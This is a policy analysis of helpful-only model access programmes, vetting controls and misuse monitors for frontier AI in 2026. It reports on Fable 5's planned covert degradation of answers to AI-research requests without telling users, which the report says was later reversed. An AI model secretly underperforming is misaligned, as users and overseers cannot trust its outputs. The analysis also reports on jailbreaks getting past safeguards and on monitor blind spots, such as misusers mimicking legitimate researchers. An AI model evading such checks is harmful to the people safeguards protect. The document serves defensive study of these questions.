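Most of what a competitor would want to copy through distillation, such as skill at programming or mathematics, is also available from a model that refuses harmful requests. Helpful-only access adds little unless the model is unreleased or the competitor gains control of many accounts. A company can't undo distillation once someone publishes the copied model's weights, but it would mainly lose a lead that would have shrunk anyway.

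Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate how much openness helps a company's competitors, because foreign governments will learn most of the information by spying. His argument covers publishing a company's capabilities and safety case, but not competitors training on a model's answers.

The small amount of text per person therefore protects best against distillation, which the respondent thought might be an exception. It offers hardly any protection against cyberattacks, which the respondent left out. Their view was more reasonable in 2025, before models could write such exploits unaided. In 2026, cyberattacks could be a minor concern only if programme members gained little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

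### What attackers can already download

Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was too late to keep these abilities from attackers because open-weight models had caught up. The developer of such a model can't monitor its use or revoke anyone's access, and few safeguards would hinder an attacker. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

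Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Z.ai, but the finding fits SaferAI's result for the earlier model. For an attacker, then, an open-weight model is already close to helpful-only, so the added harm from a restricted model comes from capabilities the open-weight model lacks.

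Researchers usually express the difference as a lag, the time since a closed model first scored as well as the best open-weight model does now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag from an index of general ability. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

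In cybersecurity the lag appears to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for this work and puts it where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Other measurements vary:

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
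| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also gives a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. The CAISI rows match GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with closed models released in February 2026 (for cybersecurity) and December 2025 (for general ability). In CAISI's tests, open-weight models were closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability, the reverse of what Raschka's and Barry's figures suggest. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI use different tests, and the measured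 lag depends heavily on the choice of test. On CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The shortest lags may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers can train on public questions or similar ones.

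Even a six-month lead matters a lot in cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similarly capable models. An attacker with the same model could have searched for the same flaws while they were still unpatched. Uren's argument is therefore strong for models about as old as the lag but weak for the newest ones. By Barry's measure, an attacker in October 2026 would have gained little in cybersecurity from a closed model more than seven months old.

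A developer could reduce the added harm considerably by waiting to share a helpful-only model until open-weight models have caught up with it in the relevant field. The developer would have to set the date by testing models in that field, because Kimi's three-month lag in general ability is weak evidence of how far behind it is at hacking. This approach wouldn't work for evaluators who need to measure a new model before its release.

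Waiting is less reassuring for biology. According to The Next Web's article on SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both biology and cybersecurity. But Opus 4.7 is weaker than the Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5 and in which Anthropic found significant uplift. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos-class models were better than AI systems built specifically for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The lag behind these models in biology could be longer, and even a small remaining advantage matters when the worst outcome is a pandemic.

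Published lags are also measured from public release, but the access that Kokotajlo proposed would cover models that companies still use only internally. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Added to Barry's figure, that would put open-weight models 9 to 13 months behind the best internal models in cybersecurity. An attacker who got into a programme for internal models would have about twice the head start of one who got into a programme for newly released models.

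## Choosing who gets access and which safeguards are lifted

A developer can lower the expected harm before anyone sends a request. Vetting reduces the share of users who are malicious, and account security stops other people from using an honest researcher's access. Usage caps and time limits make a harmful project harder to finish, and leaving safeguards on in most fields limits what someone can gain from misuse. All of these controls also keep out or slow down some honest researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic already use most of them in their trusted access programmes, which mainly serve security professionals.

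### What each control stops and whom it shuts out

Identity checks tie an account to a person whom the developer can ban and the police can find. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals who apply for the company's security programme need a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks should work best against distillation, because copiers often use thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. They do little to stop someone with genuine papers and bad intentions. They also exclude people without the right documents, and pseudonymous researchers who don't want to give the developer their real name.

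When an institution sponsors a researcher, the developer has someone to contact if the researcher's activity looks odd, and the institution risks losing its own access. Anthropic admits only organisations to the two higher tiers of its security programme. OpenAI limits its scheme for biologists to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, according to its *Life science research special access program*. Requiring sponsorship excludes independent researchers and works poorly for people on short fellowships, although fellowship researchers produced the most detailed public study of helpful-only models. Knowing who employs someone also guarantees little, since the Mythos Preview leak came through one of Anthropic's own contractors.

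A declared research plan gives auditors something to compare the transcripts with, though it won't stop a competent liar from getting in. Anthropic asks every applicant to its security programme how they will use Claude. In-house teams that want to run simulated attacks must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Plans are harder to write for exploratory work, where researchers investigate whatever odd behavior they find. Some researchers will also hesitate to describe an unpublished idea to a company that could pursue it first, or to tell the company they hope to show its safeguards don't work.

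Because misusers are rare, stricter vetting turns away many honest people for each misuser it catches. In the hypothetical programme, ten of the 10,000 researchers misuse the model. Suppose an extra check would reject eight of those ten, along with 5% of the honest researchers, or about 500 people. If each misuser has a 10% chance of success, the check would reduce the chance that at least one succeeds from about 65% to 19%. That may be worthwhile in biology, where a single success could be catastrophic, but may not be for a model that adds little to what attackers can already download.

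Account security requirements are meant to prevent theft of access. Until 15 December 2026, organisations in the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replace their access keys at least every seven days. After that date, they need a login method that a fake website cannot capture, and they can no longer use long-lived keys. Higher tiers also require company-controlled devices, restrictions on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. A bank can meet these requirements more easily than a university laboratory where students use their own laptops. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have these controls, so it partly relies on their word.

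The Mythos Preview group may have had access for three weeks. A seven-day expiry would have cut off a copied key much sooner, but it would not stop an insider who can get a new key each week and lets friends use it. Seven days also leaves plenty of time for misuse, because a model can write an exploit in half an hour.

Token caps limit how much a user can extract only if identity checks stop that user from opening a second account. They work poorly against someone who mixes misuse with ordinary work, because that person can cut the ordinary work first. In the hypothetical programme, each misuser produces 1,000 transcripts a month, 100 of them harmful. A cap of 500 transcripts would halve everyone's output, but the misuser could still produce all 100 harmful ones. Only a cap below 100 would force the misuser to produce fewer, and it would cut honest researchers' output by more than 90%. A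 cap would still leave the misuser fewer harmless transcripts among which to hide the harmful ones.

Low usage caps would hinder evaluators most, because they repeat each test many times. Anthropic does not appear to use caps to limit misuse by vetted users. Subscribers to its Max plan can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models, and can then buy more usage.

Time limits end access that is no longer needed, such as the account of a student who has left the laboratory. They also give the developer a regular occasion to check whether a project still needs a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access whenever it chooses. Short terms would exclude studies that follow a model's behavior over many months, and they make results harder to replicate. Replication also suffers when a developer retires the model. According to TrustList's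 *GPT-6-Cyber*, OpenAI will withdraw the preview of its earlier security model GPT-5.5-Cyber on 1 February 2027, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on it.

Lifting safeguards only in a researcher's own field barely limits specialists and considerably reduces the damage from a wrongly admitted applicant or a stolen account. Someone who takes over a security researcher's account still can't get help with a pathogen. This approach disadvantages researchers whose work crosses fields or belongs to a field for which the developer has no programme.

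### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone repairing the code or from someone preparing an attack, so it looked for evidence about the person making the request. Individuals could go through an automated identity check, and teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Members still could not use the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

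In April the company announced more tiers and a plan to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It did not say how many people it had admitted. The highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse less security work. It could, for instance, analyse compiled software for weaknesses without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for objective criteria that software can check, rather than central decisions about "who gets to defend themselves". Even so, OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* noted that US government agencies were not among them.

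By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. When the user then asks for an attack on a live web address, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on a local test server.

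The request in OpenAI's example contains no evidence that the user owns the address. GPT-5.5-Cyber can act on it only because OpenAI has already vetted the user and agreed on what they may do. A mistake in vetting therefore matters more at this level than at the others, so OpenAI pairs the model with stronger verification and monitoring. For members with Trusted Access, OpenAI's safeguards still block credential theft, hiding inside a compromised system, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. Since 1 June 2026, individuals who use the most permissive models have also had to turn on Advanced Account Security, OpenAI's setting for phishing-resistant logins. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing.

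OpenAI later let security companies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into products for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*. Vetted organisations had previously used the models mostly on systems they owned or had permission to test. Through these products, far more people than OpenAI has vetted can benefit from the relaxed safeguards, and the vendor has to prevent customers from misusing the products.

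OpenAI has widened Trusted Access for moderately risky models but hand-picks the first users of its riskiest one. It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its highest tier of security access, and said that all Daybreak Red customers would get it later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capabilities as "Critical", one level above those of its previous security model. A helpful-only version of a frontier model would presumably also be limited to hand-picked users.

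### Glasswing and Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and later added approximately 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, put the total in June at about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. These were mostly companies that run or protect important software, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* also listed safety testers among the priorities for further growth.

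Anthropic started to separate permissions by field with Mythos 5 in June. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still in place. No ordinary member of either group gets both permissions.

The Cyber Verification Program originally offered one level of access to Opus and Sonnet models, which are weaker than Mythos. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

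| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | The same for critical systems such as power grids, and the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

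Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access for evidence from the security industry. A testing firm can show accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference. This should stop someone from setting up a shell company and applying the next day. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence, which is fair to honest firms but also lets dishonest ones learn what evidence Anthropic accepts.

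User limits in the two higher tiers stop one approved company from giving access to a great many people. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models. If all 200 firms had 25 users each, 5,000 people would have access to the most permissive tier. That is half the number of researchers Kokotajlo had in mind, though these people work for large companies with security departments. Existing members keep their current models under the old terms, so the real number could be higher.

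Anthropic may refuse an organisation because its main business isn't defensive work, because Anthropic cannot confirm what the organisation does, or because a government could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Prohibited uses at every tier include denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and any request with stated malicious intent.

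The Life Sciences Verification Program is the counterpart for biologists. In August, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The company argued that a classifier has trouble separating legitimate research from misuse because, for example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. By 1 September, Anthropic had enrolled the program's first participants in partnership with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic has not announced how many members the program has. OpenAI's scheme for biologists also permits more detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking anything associated with weapons. Institutions request an application through their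 OpenAI account representative, so a laboratory that isn't already a customer has no obvious way to apply.

In early December 2026 the programmes stood as follows:

| Programme | Safeguards relaxed | Numbers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Cyber | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned in April | Open, with GPT-6 Cyber released first to selected Daybreak Red customers |
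| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Cyber | About 40 organisations in April, about 200 in June | Members moving to Specialized Access |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Cyber | No total given | Open |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Biology | No total given | Open |
| Life science special access (OpenAI) | Dual-use biology | No total given | By request, for selected institutions |

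### Why fewer refusals in one field are not enough

None of these programmes provides a helpful-only model. Anthropic's security programme changes only the cyber safeguards, and the company warns that members may still face refusals and blocks on permitted work. Someone measuring dangerous abilities would still sometimes be unable to tell whether the model had refused a task or failed at it, though less often than with the usual safeguards. The ban on stated malicious intent is also a problem for researchers who test how a model treats an openly malicious user, because they have to write requests that state such intent.

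OpenAI's Cyber models come closer, because the company changes the weights, not just the classifiers. It wrote in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber was trained mainly to be more permissive and should not be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The two models therefore nearly formed the matched pair that research on refusal training needs, but only for security tasks, so they would not have helped a biosecurity evaluator. OpenAI then updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to be both more permissive and more capable. The updated model scored 85.6% on the vulnerability test CyberGym, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, and an outsider can't tell how much of the difference comes from greater skill or from fewer refusals.

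A developer could use classifiers to limit a helpful-only model by field. For example, a university biosecurity group could use a model whose biology classifier flags requests without blocking them, while its cyber classifier still blocks. The group could then measure the model's knowledge of pathogens, but anyone who stole the group's account would have to get past the cyber classifier to write exploits. If that classifier failed, the model would have no trained refusals to fall back on, so the classifier would need to be better than one that protects an ordinary model. It would also interrupt some biology work, since computational biologists write a lot of code.

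### Alignment and safety researchers

None of the programmes above is for alignment research. In July 2026, participants in the forum discussion of *Model access for third-parties* knew of no way for outside researchers to have the safeguards on AI research lifted. There still appears to be no way to do so. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the availability of its November model, lists only the cyber and life sciences programmes, and neither lifts other safeguards.

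The safeguards on AI research drew the loudest protest. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make the answers less effective without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported critics' fears that academics would no longer be able to test the model reliably or do AI research in the public interest. Within days, the company apologised and made the interventions visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. By his account, the policy also covered Mythos, so researchers could not have avoided it by joining Glasswing.

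Some safety researchers can use the security programmes. The researcher whose group found cyber safeguards "a huge issue" for control work could apply for Defense Access as an individual and might hear back within two days. To have a model develop exploits, the group would need Red Team Access, which universities and nonprofits can apply for. But the accepted evidence consists of things like penetration-testing accreditation and audited security certificates, which few alignment groups have reason to hold. Anthropic also says organisations whose main work isn't defence may not be eligible.

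Evaluators who get models without refusal training arrange access individually with the developers. This can suit a few established organisations, but a doctoral student has no application process to use. The number of accounts is probably not the obstacle, since Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists. But that offer only lowers the price, and vetting 10,000 people well enough to lift safeguards would take far more work.

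A programme for alignment researchers would also need different evidence about applicants than a security programme does. Publications, a supervisor's reference and a record of responsible disclosure would be more useful than a certificate in penetration testing. A developer could admit many researchers to a tier that lifts only the AI research safeguards, and keep helpful-only access for the few whose plans require it. The main danger of the larger tier would be competitors using it to speed up development of their own models, so the developer would need to check applicants' affiliations more than their criminal records.

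### When a government decides

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government placed export controls on both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it cut off every user.

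The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. According to Anthropic, the technique therefore gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic is an interested party, but anyone with access to those models could check the claim.

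Access came back in stages. On 26 June a Commerce Department letter allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. Mythos 5 stayed limited to the approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners, and on 1 September Mythos 5.1 was also available only to a set of US organisations. Wingrove and Metz reported that OpenAI, meanwhile, gave the first preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

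The restrictions seem to have loosened since. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.2 mentions vetted organisations but no requirement that they be American. But the company still reviews every new application for Specialized Access with the US government, and in October it was still working with officials to admit more organisations in the US and abroad.

Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. A rule based on it can slow foreign intelligence services and competitors, but it does nothing about a malicious American, and it excludes most of the world's researchers. A ban on foreign nationals would, on its face, apply to the researchers at AISI, the British institute, who made progress towards a general method of defeating Fable 5's safeguards during a brief test before the launch.

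The June order also gives developers a reason to record researchers' nationality when they enrol, even if they don't select by it. A programme with those records could have kept its American members working while the company contested the order. The identity check in Anthropic's current security programme might not be enough for this, because applicants can use a driver's licence, which generally doesn't prove citizenship.

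## How automated monitors detect misuse when the model does not refuse

Vetting will let in some people who later misuse the model, and it can't prevent someone from stealing an honest user's access key. Once requests start arriving, the developer depends on monitors to detect misuse. Monitors on a public model supplement its refusals, but a helpful-only model does not refuse, and many of its users ask dangerous questions for legitimate reasons.

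### One request through a monitor

Suppose the university biosecurity group asks a helpful-only model why a virus culture keeps failing. An input classifier scores the question for signs of misuse, usually with a number between 0 and 1. An output classifier then scores the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built for its Claude models. After every token, its output classifier updates an estimate of how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

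If a monitor's score for an exchange passes a set threshold, the developer's software can block the exchange, reroute the request to a weaker model or flag the transcript for review. Blocking leaves a gap in an evaluator's results, but the evaluator can see it and exclude that question. Rerouting can do more damage, because the evaluator may mistake the weaker model's answer for the stronger model's. Flagging leaves the experiment intact but lets the answer through. A monitor on a helpful-only model will therefore mostly have to flag exchanges in the fields that a research group has permission to study.

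OpenAI accepted this when SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI switched off its production classifiers for the capability tests to bring out everything the model could do. It also gave SecureBio a version it calls "bio-railfree (helpful-only)". The name suggests that the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's report also lacked refusal training, at least in some fields.

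Lowering a monitor's threshold for flagging a transcript raises recall, the share of harmful transcripts it flags, but also raises the false positive rate, the share of legitimate transcripts it flags. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safeguards) without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. In multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate.

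SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's safeguards show the same trade-off. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. These figures count the model's own refusals as well as blocks, so a different blocking threshold can't explain the whole change.

A good classifier also needs working software around it. One outside tester of Anthropic's first version seemed to have found a way to defeat it completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had fired.

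### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic's method starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and what it should flag. An example for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals, but allows questions about common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The list of allowed content is essential because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to flag the whole subject.

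A helpful-only model then writes requests that cover every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. An ordinary model would refuse to write many of these. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which changes the wording but not the meaning. They also have a helpful-only model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and they add a large pool of harmless conversations. Finally, they fine-tune a language model on the labelled examples. When the policy changes, the developer can rewrite the constitution and repeat the process, which is much faster than collecting real cases of misuse.

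Sharma and colleagues tested a strict prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field, and use it to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gives. However, the prototype was far too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

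A later version ran on a smaller model and used a constitution about chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training, while refusal training alone blocked 14%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. False positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so researchers who often ask about chemistry may have more legitimate requests blocked.

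The researchers also compared the layers of protection on a sample of the attackers' prompts. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a model with refusal training did so for about 14%. Adding an input classifier to the refusing model cut the figure to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction, which is encouraging for a developer that wants to leave blocking classifiers on around a helpful-only model in fields the researcher doesn't study. Refusal training had little effect here because the attackers had reworded their questions to look innocent. It would stop many more of the blunt requests that an unskilled misuser might send.

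*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's improved system, in which an exchange classifier reads each answer together with its request. The earlier system judged the two separately, so an answer could pass if it looked harmless on its own. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the new classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

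The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older system, so Cunningham and colleagues put a linear probe in front of it. The probe is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as the model writes. It needs almost no extra compute because the model has already produced that activity. The probe passes only suspicious exchanges to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

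The researchers trialled this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier on its own. In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

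A probe may need extra work before it can protect a helpful-only model. OpenAI trains similar classifiers separately for each model because patterns of internal activity differ between models. A helpful-only model has different weights from the public version, so a developer would at least have to retest the probe on it. A classifier that reads only text avoids this problem. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did.

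### How much the monitors miss

OpenAI's monitor has two tiers. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then compares the content with a list of threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor's recall on a set of deliberately difficult examples was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity.

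The card also reports that, in biology, the monitor caught 87.7% of harmful prompts and 89.7% of harmful answers. If its mistakes on the two were unrelated, it would miss both in about 1.3% of cases. The overall figure implies that it missed both in 5.2%, so when it misses a harmful prompt, it often misses the answer too. In cybersecurity, reading the prompt seems to add very little, since recall on answers alone was already 79.8%.

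A fixed set of examples can't measure how a monitor performs against someone who keeps adapting. Britain's AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. AISI's testers had advantages a real attacker would not have, such as the exact wording of the policy and immediate feedback from the classifiers. Outside testers also found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring in 2026.

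A misuser inside a research programme has an easier task than AISI's testers did. The model already complies, and the monitor covering the misuser's own field flags without blocking, so the misuser only has to look like the other researchers.

### Why most flags fall on honest researchers

The hypothetical programme produces 10 million transcripts a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Suppose its monitor has a recall of 90%, between OpenAI's figures for cybersecurity and biology, and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 of the harmful transcripts and 99,990 of the legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, is 0.9%, or about one in 112.

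The general formula is:

*precision = (recall × harmful share) ÷ (recall × harmful share + false positive rate × legitimate share)*

When misuse is rare, the false positive rate matters far more than recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 0.9% to 1%, while halving the false positive rate would almost double it. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one in 11,000 legitimate transcripts.

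Anthropic's improved system comes fairly close to that on ordinary traffic. If it flagged 0.05% of legitimate transcripts in the hypothetical programme and caught 90% of harmful ones, about 15% of its flags would be correct. But evaluators and red teamers with a helpful-only model routinely ask about pathogens or exploits, which most Claude users don't.

Researchers' requests can be identical to a real misuser's, so even a better classifier can't tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous biology work as ordinary research.

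In a programme where many people do red teaming, a false positive rate of 30% is plausible. At that rate, the monitor would flag about 3 million transcripts a month, and only 0.03% of those would be harmful.

| False positive rate | Harmful transcripts flagged | Legitimate transcripts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 900 | About 5,000 | 15% |
| 1% | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 30% | 900 | About 3,000,000 | 0.03% |

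At a false positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds that a transcript is harmful by 90. At 30%, it only triples them, from one in 10,000 to about three in 10,000. Human auditors could not read 3 million transcripts a month. The developer could raise the threshold to get fewer flags, but if harmful and legitimate transcripts get similar scores, recall would fall about as fast as the number of false alarms.

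Developers have recently reported large gains in precision, but they don't always define false positives the same way. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". If the classifier flags a vaccine researcher's virology question and Fable passes it to a weaker model, that flag is not a false positive by Anthropic's definition, because the classifier is intended to catch virology. It would count as one under the definition used for the hypothetical programme, because the researcher's work is legitimate.

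In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported in its September announcement of Fable 5.1 that the new classifier fires 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine than the one Fable 5 launched with. In its original August post, Anthropic gave 85% as the reduction in biology-related interventions across its products, which is a broader measure.

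According to the September announcement, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, will see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Elsewhere in the announcement, the figure is 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, so the classifier would intervene less even if it were no better at recognising misuse.

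An 85% cut in false positives would help the hypothetical programme a good deal. If the false-positive rate started at 1%, flags would fall to about 16,000 a month and precision would rise to almost 6%. But Anthropic achieved that reduction on elementary questions, for which researchers seldom need a helpful-only model.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Some misuse cannot be detected from a single transcript. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. According to the same page, espionage and data extortion campaigns may show up only when the company analyses many requests together. Someone could also divide a harmful project into questions that each look like routine laboratory or programming work.

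When misuse takes many requests, the developer also has more chances to detect it. OpenAI expects that making a biological weapon would require repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so it is less worried about one answer getting through. Anthropic likewise thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

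In the hypothetical programme, each misuser produces 100 harmful transcripts a month. Even a monitor with a recall of only 10% would have less than one chance in 30,000 of missing all 100 if its mistakes were independent. They aren't, because a misuser who finds a way of writing that avoids flags will keep using it. The monitor will still usually flag a persistent misuser at some point, but noticing those flags among everyone else's is harder.

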